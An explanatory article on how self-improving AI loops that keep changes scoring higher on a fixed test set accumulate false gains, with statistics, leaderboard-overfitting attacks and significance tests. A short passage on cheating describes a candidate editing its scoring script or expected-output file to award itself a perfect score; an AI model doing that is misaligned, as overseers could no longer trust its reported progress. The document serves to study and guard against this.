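# Overfitting a fixed test set through repeated accept-or-reject testing of self-modifications

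## How an accept-or-reject loop works and where chance enters

A self-improving AI system changes parts of itself, such as its instructions, tools or source code, to do its tasks better. Most current systems of this kind make a change, run the changed version on a fixed set of test items, and keep the change if the score is good enough. Over many rounds, this procedure selects good changes but also lucky ones, because any score on a finite set of items is partly luck. When the system uses the same items for every decision, it can become tuned to those items without getting better at the task they represent. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it makes the gains recorded in the log larger than the real ones.

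Each round starts from the incumbent, the version of the system currently in use. A proposer, often the same language model that runs the system, writes one or more candidates, which are copies of the incumbent with a change such as a reworded instruction or a new tool for searching files. The proposer may first read a few tasks that the incumbent got wrong. The system then runs each candidate on the test set, a fixed collection of items reserved for these decisions, and applies an acceptance rule to the results. A candidate that passes becomes the new incumbent, and the next proposals build on it. If none passes, the incumbent stays and the proposer proposes a different change.

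The usual rule is to accept any candidate that scores higher than the current version. Shawn (2026), in *PACE*, calls this rule greedy and describes it as near-universal in such loops. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, find it in optimizers that rewrite prompts, agents that revise their own memories and tools, and searches that evolve whole programs. The test sets can be very small, with 40 items in Shawn's loops and 16, 64 or 256 in Hu and Tang's main experiments.

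The original plan for self-modifying programs relied on proofs instead of tests. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after formally proving that making the rewrite now yields higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to search. If the axioms are right, chance plays no part in the decision. But the machine must ignore every improvement it cannot prove within its limits of time and memory, which for learning systems is nearly all of them. For example, nobody can prove that a new search tool will help a language-model agent, because the answer depends on the details of the model's training. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to obtaining the required model and proof. The original design could already handle uncertainty through probabilities. Current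 systems, including the one described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), therefore use benchmark scores, which are estimates subject to error.

### True score, measured score and two kinds of noise

To say how large that error is, one needs something for the score to be an estimate of. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imagined population of items. The true score of a system is its expected score on new items from that population. The measured score is its average on the items actually drawn. For items marked right or wrong, the standard error of a measured accuracy $p$ on $n$ independent items is

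$$\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}.$$

A score of 70% on 1,000 items has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, so any true score between roughly 67% and 73% would fit the result. If the test has only 40 items, the standard error is more than 7 points, which can easily hide a 2-point improvement from an edit.

A false acceptance occurs when the loop accepts a candidate whose true score is no higher than the incumbent's. The optimism gap is the gain measured on the test set minus the true gain. Researchers can't observe true scores directly, so they estimate them on an audit set, which is separate data that never influences the search.

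The error in a measured score has two parts, which call for different remedies. One is run-to-run noise, the variation between repeated evaluations of the same version on the same items. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. One agent, built on the model Qwen3-32B, solved 22.3% of the tasks on average, but its individual runs ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. These runs used temperature 0, at which a model should always pick its most probable next token, but rounding and the batching of requests still make runs diverge. A loop that scored the incumbent on its worst run and an identical copy on its best would record a gain of 5.4 points.

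Test-set noise comes from which items happen to be in the test. In an example from Wang (2025), *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, model A gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B gets 52. Each model always gives the same answers, so re-running the test would give the same scores. But for a model that knows half of the questions in the population, the number right varies across draws of 100 questions with a standard deviation of 5, so a two-question lead doesn't reliably show that B is better.

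Averaging over repeats reduces run-to-run noise but not test-set noise. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of answering an item correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two thirds of the variance of a single evaluation is then run-to-run noise. Answering every item twice cuts the total variance by a third, answering six times cuts it by five ninths, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Small gains also take many runs to detect. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the power analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues found that it takes about 9 runs to detect a 2-point gain and about 36 to detect a 1-point gain.

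Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a shortcut to reducing noise. In a true-or-false version of the same case, making the model always give its more probable answer means it gets each item either always right or always wrong. The variance of a single evaluation stays the same, but all of it is now test-set noise, which averaging repeated runs cannot remove.

A candidate that won through a lucky run will probably score lower when the loop tests it again on the same items. But if it won because it happens to suit those items, it will look just as good every time, so repeating the evaluation only reinforces the mistake of accepting it.

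### Three sources of false acceptance

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) traces false acceptances to three sources: choosing the best of several candidates within a round, testing over many rounds, and proposing candidates shaped by earlier results on the same items.

Picking the top-scoring candidate within a round favours whichever one had the luckiest measurement error, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose four candidates are all as good as the incumbent, and the measured gain of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2 points. Each candidate's measured gain is zero on average, but the highest of the four averages about 2.1 points, because the expected maximum of four standard normal draws is 1.03. With sixteen candidates, the expected maximum is 1.77, so the highest measured gain would average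 about 3.5 points.

Real differences between candidates reduce this effect but do not remove it. In Hu and Tang's model, if the true effects of candidates have variance $s^2$ and the independent errors have variance $e^2$, the real share of the winner's lead over the average candidate is $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$. If $s$ is 1 point and $e$ is 2 points, one fifth of the lead is real and the rest is luck. When Hu and Tang had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and picked winners on 16 items, the real share was between 1% and 51%, depending on the model and the task.

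Over many rounds, false acceptances become likely even with a single candidate per round. If a strict acceptance rule passes a useless candidate only 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false acceptance is 64% after 20 independent tests of useless candidates and above 99% after 100. The greedy rule is far more lenient, since a candidate as good as the incumbent beats it almost half the time, ignoring ties. Shawn ran greedy loops where no real gain was available, and they accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, of which 72% to 100% were false when checked on the audit set.

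These acceptances do harm when a candidate is worse than what it replaces, and many are. Suppose every candidate lowers the true score by 1 point and the error of a measured gain again has a standard deviation of 2. A greedy loop with one candidate per round accepts about 31% of them. Over 20 rounds, it accepts about six candidates and loses about 6 points of true score, while the measured gains in its log add up to about 8 points. With four candidates per round and independent errors, it accepts a candidate in about 77% of rounds. Hu and Tang prove the general form of this result for a loop that draws a fresh test set every round, so the decline in this example doesn't depend on reusing test items.

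The remaining source of chance depends on reusing the test set. A search is adaptive when later candidates depend on earlier results from the same test set. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out that data analysis is normally adaptive, because people form new hypotheses after seeing how the previous ones fared. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) give an extreme example, an attack on the leaderboard of a machine learning competition. The attacker has to guess a long list of hidden yes-or-no labels without knowing anything about them. The attacker submits many lists of coin flips, discards every list that scored below one half, and takes a majority vote of the rest for each label.

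Each surviving list agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, by luck, and the vote adds these slight agreements together. Blum and Hardt's experiment used 4,000 labels to score the leaderboard. By a normal approximation, starting from 400 random lists, the vote would get about 57% of those labels right, while the best single list would get only about 52%. On 8,000 other labels not used in the scoring, the vote stays at 50%. Something similar can happen with a self-improving agent that has no intention to cheat. If it merges several edits that each scored a little higher on the test set, it also adds up small agreements with those items, and some of them will be accidental.

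Drawing fresh test items in every round cures this problem but not the other two. Each candidate then exists before anyone draws the items used to test it. Earlier results may still have shaped the candidate, but they carry no information about which new items will happen to suit it, so its measured score is right on average and an ordinary significance test has its stated error rate. The winner's curse remains because the loop still picks the highest of several noisy scores. Errors still accumulate because a 5% risk of error in each round adds up over a hundred rounds. Both problems come from the number of comparisons, and a stricter threshold that accounts for that number can control them.

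Correcting for the number of tests does not guard against the majority vote, which is test number 401. A standard correction for 401 tests, holding the overall risk at 5%, would require a score about 3 points above chance on 4,000 labels, and the vote scores 7 points above chance. The correction assumes that each candidate is independent of the test items, but the attacker built the vote from information about those items. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) describes an old version of this problem in regression analysis, called Freedman's paradox. An analyst picks variables because they match the data, then runs a standard test of the fit on the same data, and the resulting p-value does not account for the selection.

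Reusing a test set may also prevent some of the false acceptances that would occur with fresh items. If the incumbent owes part of its score to luck on the reused items, the next candidate needs a higher score on those same items to replace it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It can also cause real improvements to be rejected.

### Cheating and copied answers

Everything so far assumes that the scoring code works and that the system has not seen the answers. Scores also rise when either assumption fails, and the statistics of repeated testing do not protect against this.

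A candidate that can edit the scoring script, or the file that holds the expected outputs, can give itself a perfect score. Testing on fresh items does not reveal the cheating if the same script scores them, and a stricter significance threshold only makes the faked result look more reliable when it passes. Wu and colleagues therefore make their guarantees conditional on keeping the evaluator, the access to test data and the record of past tests in a protected layer that no candidate can bypass or rewrite.

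Copied answers come from the model's training data. SWE-bench is so widely used that Zhang and colleagues think the training sets of large models likely include it, which was one of their reasons for also testing on a lesser-known benchmark, Polyglot. Like adaptive overfitting, memorisation gives an advantage that vanishes on new items, but this advantage is present at the first measurement, before the loop has selected anything. If the incumbent and the candidate run on the same unchanged model, memorisation can raise both scores by a similar amount, so the measured gain may be roughly right even if both scores are too high.

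## How fast measured gains can part from real ones

If no candidate is ever better than the incumbent, every gain in the log is false. The size of the false gain depends on how the candidates are related as well as how many are tested. On a test set of 1,000 items, 100 unrelated candidates produce a false gain of about 4 points, while a series of 100 small edits, each building on the last, can produce twice that.

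### The best of many unrelated candidates

Take $k$ candidates with the same true score, and let their measured scores have independent, normally distributed errors with standard error $\sigma$. The largest error will lie roughly where one draw in $k$ is expected to land. For large $x$, a normal draw exceeds $x$ standard errors with probability of about $e^{-x^2/2}/(x\sqrt{2\pi})$. Setting this equal to $1/k$ and dropping the factor that varies slowly gives

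$$\text{largest error} \approx \sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}.$$

*Extremes and Records* (Sabhapandit, 2019) derives this as the leading term for large $k$. It is too high for the numbers of candidates that matter in a self-improvement run, giving 3.0 standard errors for 100 candidates when the expected maximum is 2.5. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a closer approximation. For any $k$ from 2 to 100 million, it puts the expected maximum at about $(0.2069\ln\ln k+0.942)^4$ standard errors, which is 2.50 for 100 candidates, 2.97 for 400 and 3.24 for 1,000.

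On a test of 1,000 items, the score of a system with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 1.45 points, so the best of 100 such systems will score about 73.6%. On 40 items, the standard error is 7.2 points, and the best of 100 will score about 18 points above its true accuracy.

The illusory gain grows very slowly with $k$. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 adds only 0.7 standard errors, and reaching five standard errors would take about two million candidates.

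This is the winner's curse in its simplest form. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It arises even when every estimate is unbiased. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies the term "winner's curse" to prompt and program search, where it means the gap between the winner's score on the reused items and the score that the whole procedure of tuning and deploying would get on fresh data.

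Because of the optimizer's curse, a loop can pick the best candidate and still record too large a gain for it. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three alternatives whose estimates have a standard error of 1. If all three are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 on average. If their true values lie 2 apart, the best alternative has the highest estimate 92% of the time, but the highest estimate is still too high by 0.21 on average. Shrinking the winner's estimate towards a more plausible value can correct for this.

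### How many worthless candidates get in

Most loops test candidates one after another, and the number of worthless ones they accept depends on how they treat the incumbent's score. If a loop stores the score the incumbent had when it was accepted and compares every later candidate with it, a worthless candidate gets in only by setting a new record. If all the true scores are equal and the errors are independent, the second score has a 1/2 chance of being the highest so far, the third has a 1/3 chance, and so on. These probabilities don't depend on the shape of the error distribution because only the order of the scores matters, as *A record-driven growth process* (2008) explains.

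The incumbent's own score is the first in the sequence. The expected number of acceptances among $k$ worthless candidates is therefore

$$\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1{k+1}\approx \ln k-0.42,$$

or about 4 in 100 and 6.5 in 1,000. The last of them holds the highest score of the whole run, so its stored score is too high by about 2.5 standard errors after 100 candidates, just as if the loop had tested them all at once and picked the best.

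Now suppose the loop scores the incumbent again in every round, with fresh noise. The incumbent no longer keeps a lucky score, so the loop accepts about half of worthless candidates, ignoring ties.

In this case the incumbent's measured score does not drift upwards, but a log that sums the winning margins will show steady progress. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. If a rejected candidate counts as a gain of zero, the average gain per round is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, or 0.56 standard errors. After 100 rounds the margins add up to about 56 standard errors, while a new measurement of the final version would on average show no gain. Evaluators should therefore compare the last version directly with the first instead of adding up the margins.

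Shawn's greedy loops accepted 13 to 21 candidates per run when there was no real gain to find. A loop with stored scores and unrelated candidates would need more than half a million candidates to expect even 13 acceptances. Shawn sampled the agent at temperature 0.7, which makes scores vary between tests of the same agent, and the counts look much more like the result of this fresh noise. They don't prove it, though, because if each candidate is a small edit of the incumbent, a loop can accept many worthless ones even when the answers never vary between tests.

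### Small edits that build on each other

Candidates in a self-improvement loop are usually related. Two unrelated systems with 70% accuracy would differ in outcome on 42% of the items, since one is right and the other wrong with probability $2\times0.7\times0.3$. A reworded instruction might change the outcome on only 2%. Each comparison is then less noisy, but over many rounds the illusory gain is larger than it would be with unrelated candidates.

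Suppose the current system gets 700 of 1,000 test items right, and its true accuracy is also 70%. Each candidate changes the outcome on about 20 random items. On average it fixes ten and breaks ten, and its true accuracy stays at 70%. The system always gives the same answers, so there is no run-to-run noise. The net change in the number of correct test answers has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5 items.

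The loop keeps a candidate whenever the net change is positive. Counting rejected candidates as zero, the gain averages 0.4 standard deviations per round. That is 1.8 items, or 0.18 percentage points.

These small gains add up because each accepted edit keeps most of the outcomes that earlier rounds selected by chance. An edit that changes 20 outcomes leaves the other 980 unchanged, so it needs only a little luck on those 20 to beat the record, whereas an unrelated candidate would have to be lucky on the whole test set. The illusory gain is therefore nearly proportional to the number of rounds at first. If the initial rate continued, the gain would reach 18 points after 100 rounds.

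The gap grows more slowly over time because later edits can undo lucky gains. For the true accuracy to stay at 70%, an edit must break each right item with probability 1/70 and fix each wrong item with probability 1/30. Once the measured score is $g$ points above the true one, the test set contains $10g$ more right items to break and $10g$ fewer wrong ones to fix. The average candidate then fixes $10-g/3$ items and breaks $10+g/7$. At a gap of 8 points, it fixes 7.3 and breaks 11.1, so it scores almost four items below the incumbent. Some candidates still beat the incumbent by chance, but the average gain per round falls to 0.04 points.

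Under a normal approximation, summing the expected gains from each round gives an illusory gain of 1.6 points after 10 rounds, 5.6 after 50, 8.3 after 100 and about 11 after 200. The loop accepts roughly 26 of the first 100 candidates. True accuracy stays at 70% throughout, but measured accuracy on the test set reaches 78% after 100 rounds.

The result hardly depends on the size of the edits. If each edit changes 1% or 5% of the items instead of 2%, the gain after 100 rounds is still about 8 points. Larger edits gain more per round at first, but they also change more of the answers that were already right by chance.

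A more fragile assumption is that every edit affects a new random selection from the whole test set. Real edits may keep changing the same borderline items, because a capable model will get the easy ones right and the hardest ones wrong whatever the prompt. If only 200 items can change, and half of them are right at the start, the gain after 100 rounds is about 3.5 points. The 8-point figure is therefore best read as the gain from luck when edits can change many different items.

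Selections can build on each other even faster if the loop also chooses among many candidates each round. In *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions*, Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues (2016) simulated 120 data points with 1,000 features and shuffled the values to be predicted, so that no feature was truly related to them. About a third of the data served as the test set behind a public leaderboard. In each round, an attacker tried adding every remaining feature to a regression model, one at a time, and kept the last one that improved the leaderboard score.

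After ten rounds, the model's mean squared error on the leaderboard was around 0.4. Its expected error on new data was close to 1, the same as always predicting the average. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, far more than most agents could make, but only ten selections. It succeeded even though the leaderboard used a form of the Ladder, Blum and Hardt's method of withholding any score that does not clearly beat the previous best.

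### The worst case: combining the scores

The small-edit loop uses each result once, to keep or drop a candidate. An attacker who sees the scores can also combine candidates, as in Blum and Hardt's majority-vote attack. Reversing every answer in a random list that scores below one half works better than discarding the list. A list that scored 48% then scores 52%, without another query.

The attacker scores 400 random answer lists on a test of $n = 1{,}000$ yes-or-no items. The score of a random list has a standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or 1.58 percentage points. The attacker then flips every answer in the lists that score below 50%, so all 400 score at least 50%. Their average score is 1.26 points above 50%, because the mean absolute value of a normal error is 0.8 standard deviations.

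Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) prove in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that, given the scores, the 400 votes on any one item are independent and each is right with a probability equal to its list's score. This holds because the attacker drew the lists independently and each score gives information only about its own list. On average about 205 votes are right, with a standard deviation of 10. The majority is right unless the count falls more than half a standard deviation below average, so it is right on about 69% of the items.

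For $k$ lists and $n$ items, the expected lead in votes grows in proportion to $k/\sqrt n$, while the random spread of the vote count grows only as $\sqrt k$. Dividing the lead by the spread gives growth with $\sqrt{k/n}$. With the constants filled in, the measured accuracy of the majority vote is

$$\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right)\approx\frac12+\frac1\pi\sqrt{\frac kn},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the approximation on the right holds while $k$ is well below $n$. The true accuracy stays at 50%.

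The best single list among the 400 would score only about 55%. The attacker would need more than $10^{30}$ unrelated lists to reach 69% by picking the best one. Rounding the scores gives little protection, because Blum and Hardt prove that the $\sqrt{k/n}$ growth persists even when scores are off by as much as $1/\sqrt n$, which is about 3 points on 1,000 items.

The vote also wastes some information because it gives a list that scored 50.1% the same weight as one that scored 54%. Feldman and colleagues weight each vote by how strongly the list's score supports it, and prove that this is the best possible rule for an attacker who submits random lists and decides each item separately. By the same normal approximation, the weighted vote would get about 74% of the 1,000 items right.

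The small-edit loop comes close to this attack. The table gives the illusory gain in percentage points on 1,000 yes-or-no items, for systems whose true accuracy stays at 50%.

| Way of searching | 100 tests | 400 tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| Keep the best of unrelated candidates | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| Keep every 2% edit that raises the score | 9 | 17 |
| Simple majority vote, worse lists reversed | 10 | 19 |

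The result in the middle row requires no attacker and no access to the scores beyond each accept-or-reject decision. It does assume that the effects of edits are scattered at random over the test items, which is the assumption most likely to fail in a real agent. A proposer that reads failed tasks and writes general instructions searches a much narrower space than one that flips answers at random, though how much narrower has to be measured.

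Illusory gains also take more queries when each item has more possible answers. With $m$ possible labels, a random list is right on only one item in $m$, and the attacker learns little about the right label from most of the wrong answers. Feldman and colleagues show that the number of queries needed for a given illusory gain grows at least in proportion to $m$. They also attacked ImageNet, an image benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 labels. Their attacks could use the predictions of a good existing model, for example to narrow each image down to its two most likely labels. The best attack gained about 3 points with 5,000 queries, whereas the formula for yes-or-no items gives 10 points for a test set of that size.

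This comparison applies only partly to agent benchmarks. A coding task has so many possible answers that random guessing would almost never solve it. But if some versions of the system already solve the task and others fail it, the outcome is again close to binary, and accept-or-reject testing of small edits can select for success. Feldman and colleagues similarly suggest reading $n$ as the number of items that are hard to classify and $m$ as the number of labels that remain plausible for them.

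### When good proposals run out

Real runs contain some good proposals among the worthless ones. How far one can trust an accepted change then depends on the mix. Let $\pi$ be the share of proposals that are truly better than the incumbent. Let $b$ be the probability that the loop accepts a truly better proposal, and $a$ the probability that it accepts a worthless one. The share of accepted changes that are false is

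$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,a}{(1-\pi)\,a+\pi\,b}.$$

Suppose every good proposal brings a real gain equal to one standard error of the measured difference, and every other proposal is as good as the incumbent. With fresh noise in each round, the greedy rule accepts 84% of the good proposals and half of the worthless ones. A test with a 5% error rate accepts only 26% of the good ones and 5% of the worthless ones. The false shares are then as follows.

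| Truly good proposals | False share, greedy rule | False share, 5% test |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 20% | 70% | 44% |
| 10% | 84% | 63% |
| 2% | 97% | 90% |

With a 5% error rate, a worthless proposal has at most a 5% chance of passing. The share of accepted changes that are worthless can be much higher than 5%, and if nearly all proposals are worthless, most of those that pass will be too.

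During a run, $\pi$ will usually fall. Early rounds can fix faults such as a missing tool or a misleading instruction, which leaves fewer to find later. The remaining improvements also tend to be smaller, which lowers $b$, because a small real gain is harder to tell from noise. If the loop re-scores the incumbent, $a$ stays the same, because $a$ then depends only on the noise and the acceptance rule. In the limit where real gains are too small for the test to detect, $b$ equals $a$ and the false share is $1-\pi$, as if the loop accepted proposals at random. Late entries in a log of accepted changes are therefore less trustworthy than early ones, even if they passed the same test by the same margin.

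Stored scores change these results somewhat. If the incumbent's stored score is 2.5 standard errors too high, a worthless candidate with an independent error beats it only 0.6% of the time, and a candidate that is truly better by one standard error beats it only 7% of the time. If 10% of proposals are that much better and the rest are worthless, the false share among new acceptances falls to about 46%, but 93% of the real improvements are rejected.

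Shawn's loops fit the general pattern. In one set-up, the agent started with a deliberately harmful instruction, so removing it would bring a large real gain. The greedy rule then accepted about three changes per run, of which 30% to 42% were false on the audit set, compared with 72% to 100% when there was no real gain to find. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the base rate, because the set-up without a real gain also used the noisier, sampled agent, and an audit set of 120 items will misclassify some changes.

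## Comparing one candidate with the incumbent

A statistical test can limit the probability of accepting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, as long as the proposer had no information about the test items when it made the candidate. Reusing a test set breaks this condition, but if the method for comparing one candidate with the incumbent is flawed, the loop will make bad decisions even with fresh items.

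### A model or a training procedure

Suppose an agent lowers the learning rate in its own training script, trains a new model and finds that the model scores higher. The loop could keep that model, or it could use the lower learning rate for all future training. Wu and colleagues point out that these decisions need different evidence. A comparison of two frozen models gains one observation from each new test item that both answer, but a comparison of two training procedures needs a new pair of training runs, one under each procedure, for each observation. This is because a single trained model is only one sample of what its procedure can produce, however many items it answers.

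After an edit to a prompt or a tool, the system is ready to run, so it counts as a frozen model. If the agent's answers vary between runs, each observation consists of a new item and one run of each version on that item.

Testing a frozen model usually takes far less time than testing a training procedure. Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier in a short loop with two rounds of candidates. Training took about four hours on one graphics card, but comparing a candidate with the incumbent on 25,000 randomly drawn images took half a minute. Thirty observations comparing two training procedures would require sixty training runs.

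In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants compete to find the procedure that trains a small language model to a fixed validation loss in the shortest time. METR (2026) counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, four of them credited to AI agents. Because the loss varies between runs, the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT*, the contest's code repository, require enough training runs to show at p < 0.01 that the mean loss is no higher than 3.28. Every run uses the same validation text, so this test measures how reliably a procedure reaches the target on that text but doesn't measure test-set noise.

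### Wins, losses and the sign test

For a frozen system with right-or-wrong scores, the loop runs both versions on the same items. An item is a win if only the candidate gets it right and a loss if only the incumbent does. All other items are ties, and the test ignores them. If the two versions have the same true score, wins and losses are equally likely, so each disagreement is like the toss of a fair coin. With $W$ wins among $M$ disagreements, the p-value is the probability of at least $W$ heads in $M$ tosses:

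$$p = \frac{1}{2^M}\sum_{k=W}^{M}\binom{M}{k}.$$

This is the exact one-sided sign test, also called the exact McNemar test. A candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent is even less likely to get so many wins than an equally good one. Accepting only when $p$ is at most 5% therefore keeps the probability of accepting a given candidate that is no better than the incumbent at or below 5%.

With 60 wins and 40 losses, $p$ is 2.8%, so the candidate passes at the 5% level but not at 1%. With 58 wins and 42 losses, $p$ is 6.7% and it fails at both levels. The number of ties doesn't affect $p$, but it does affect the size of the gain. A lead of 20 items is a gain of 10 points on a test set of 200 items, but only 0.1 points on one of 20,000. With four disagreements or fewer, no candidate can pass at 5%, because even four wins and no losses give a $p$ of 6.25%.

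Wu and colleagues used this test in their image-classifier loop. The first candidate had 3,941 wins and 954 losses, so the loop adopted it. The next candidate scored 0.43 points above the new incumbent on the images used to select it, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses on the test, so the loop kept the incumbent.

Running both versions on the same items, called pairing, removes the variance that comes from one version getting easier items than the other. If each version ran on its own set of $n$ items and both had a true accuracy of 70%, the variance of the measured gain would be $0.42/n$, however similar the versions were. With pairing, it is about $d/n$, where $d$ is the fraction of items that exactly one version gets right. If $d$ is 10%, pairing reduces the variance about as much as using four times as many items.

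According to Wang, two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, must differ by 11 percentage points for an unpaired comparison to reach the 5% significance level. A paired comparison requires a difference of 8 points, or 2 to 4 points if it also averages over many answers to each problem.

### How many items a comparison needs

Let $\Delta$ be the true gain that the test should be able to detect. The measured gain has a standard error of about $\sqrt{d/n}$. To pass, it must exceed $z_\alpha$ standard errors, where $z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a one-sided error rate of 5%. For the candidate to pass 80% of the time, the true gain must lie a further $z_\beta = 0.84$ standard errors above that threshold. Solving for $n$ gives

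$$n = \frac{(z_\alpha+z_\beta)^2\,d}{\Delta^2}.$$

With 10% disagreement and a true gain of 1 point, this comes to about 6,200 items. Halving the gain quadruples the number. Miller derives a more general formula that also covers partial scores and repeated answers. It uses a two-sided test, which would need about 7,800 items here, but a one-sided test is enough for a loop that only tests whether the candidate is better.

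When an agent's answers vary between runs, some of the disagreement $d$ comes from that variation rather than from the edit. Across the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues ran on 500 tasks, the median standard deviation between runs was 1.5 points. If the outcomes of different tasks vary independently, two runs of the same agent would disagree on more than 20% of the tasks, even without an edit.

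Many loops use far fewer items than the formula requires. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a method that improves an agent's harness (the software around the model) using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and keeps the other 450 for evaluation. The table gives the smallest gain, in percentage points, that a one-sided 5% test would detect 80% of the time with one run per item.

| Test set | Items | 10% disagreement | 20% disagreement |
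|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shawn | 40 | none | 18 |
| *HarnessCompass* | 50 | none | 16 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Sun and colleagues, smaller set | 2,000 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Sun and colleagues, larger set | 10,000 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

"None" means that no gain would be large enough. On 40 items with 10% disagreement, a candidate that won every disagreement would pass only 37% of the time, because passing requires at least five disagreements and there would usually be fewer.

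Forty items can still be enough to detect a very large gain. When Shawn planted a harmful instruction, removing it raised accuracy by 57 points for one model and 74 for another. A paired test with a fixed number of items accepted exactly one change per run, and none of these acceptances was false.

Small test sets also make negative results hard to interpret. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 into 45 for the search, 10 for choosing the best harness and 34 for the final test. On the final tasks, the chosen harness gained 1.2 points with one model, showed no change with another and lost 1.4 points with a third. If two harnesses get different results on 20% of tasks and each task is run once, a 34-task test can reliably detect only gains of about 19 points or more. Repeated runs would lower that figure, but the result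 is still much better evidence against a large gain on new tasks than against a gain of 2 or 3 points.

Answering the same items repeatedly can partly make up for a shortage of new ones. In an example from Miller with 198 items, answering each item ten times instead of once lowers the smallest detectable gain from 13 points to about 7.5. Repeats help most when the two versions are closely related. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, Wang found that the noise from the choice of test items was only about a sixth of the noise from variation between repeated answers. Averaging 36 answers per item would cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its single-answer value.

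When a version answers each item several times, its score on an item can be a fraction, so the sign test no longer applies. The loop can instead average each version's score on each item, take the difference between the two versions, and run a paired test on those differences. It should not count the repeats as extra items. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that counting them that way understates the standard error.

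### The smallest gain worth accepting

A strict test on a small test set rejects most small improvements. If the candidate and incumbent disagree on 10% of 500 items, a candidate that is truly 1 percentage point better passes a test at the 5% significance level 17% of the time. A run that produced ten such candidates would keep about two.

Whether the 5% test works better than the greedy rule depends on how many of the proposals are good. Suppose every proposal raises or lowers the true score by 1 point, and the loop tests each on 500 fresh items. The 5% test accepts 17% of the good proposals and 1% of the bad ones, while the greedy rule accepts 76% and 24%. If more than about 28% of the proposals are good, the greedy rule raises the true score more on average, despite its many false acceptances. If fewer than 24% are good, the greedy rule lowers the true score on average, while the 5% test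 still raises it as long as more than about 5% are good. The 5% test is therefore most useful late in a run, when good proposals have become rare.

Sun and colleagues measured how much a significance test slows progress in live loops. A language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest cover, and each run lasted 200 rounds. With 2,000 test items, a greedy loop that took the best candidate in each round gained 7.0 points of true accuracy, with 75 false acceptances over 30 runs. A loop that applied a one-sided McNemar test at 5% to each candidate gained 6.5 points, with four false acceptances. With 10,000 items, both loops gained 7.2 points, with 71 false acceptances in the greedy loop and three in the loop that used the test.

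A real gain can be too small to justify a longer prompt, which costs money on every call, or extra code, which makes later changes harder. Sun and colleagues therefore set a threshold $\gamma$ and count an acceptance as false if the true gain is no larger than $\gamma$. Showing that a gain exceeds a positive $\gamma$ takes more data than showing that it exceeds zero. For a candidate that is truly 1 point better, raising $\gamma$ from zero to half a point increases the number of items needed from about 6,200 to 25,000.

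OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest, in which entrants trained small language models within ten minutes, used both a minimum improvement and a significance test to judge new records. A new record had to beat the old one by at least 0.005 nats, a unit of prediction loss, with evidence at p < 0.01, according to Mintlify's *record submissions*, a guide for entrants. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* reports more than 2,000 submissions, most from people using coding agents. Many were small changes to existing top entries.

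Requiring a minimum measured gain does not replace a statistical test. Suppose a loop accepts any candidate that scores at least 2 points higher than the incumbent, and the two versions disagree on 10% of items. A candidate that is no better than the incumbent would then pass about 9% of the time on a 500-item test set and about 40% of the time on a 40-item one.

### Common mistakes

A stored score for the incumbent can bias the comparison against the candidate if it came from a lucky run. One of the agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 23.9% of the tasks on average over ten runs, but 26.4% in its best run. If a loop had stored that best score, a candidate would need to average 2.5 points more than the incumbent to match it. If answers vary between runs, the loop should run the incumbent again alongside each candidate.

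A single run of each version can also mislead. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), one configuration led another by 0.054 on a family of tasks, and one task contributed an advantage of 0.300. Without repeated runs, nobody could tell whether the lead was stable.

Testing candidates on different splits of the data loses the benefit of pairing, because a candidate can then win by getting easier items. Changing the baseline also makes the comparison less reliable. Wu and colleagues report that a candidate gained an average of 1.5 points across 30 matched pairs of training runs on CIFAR-100, an image benchmark. An earlier comparison with a different baseline had shown a gain of 5.5 points.

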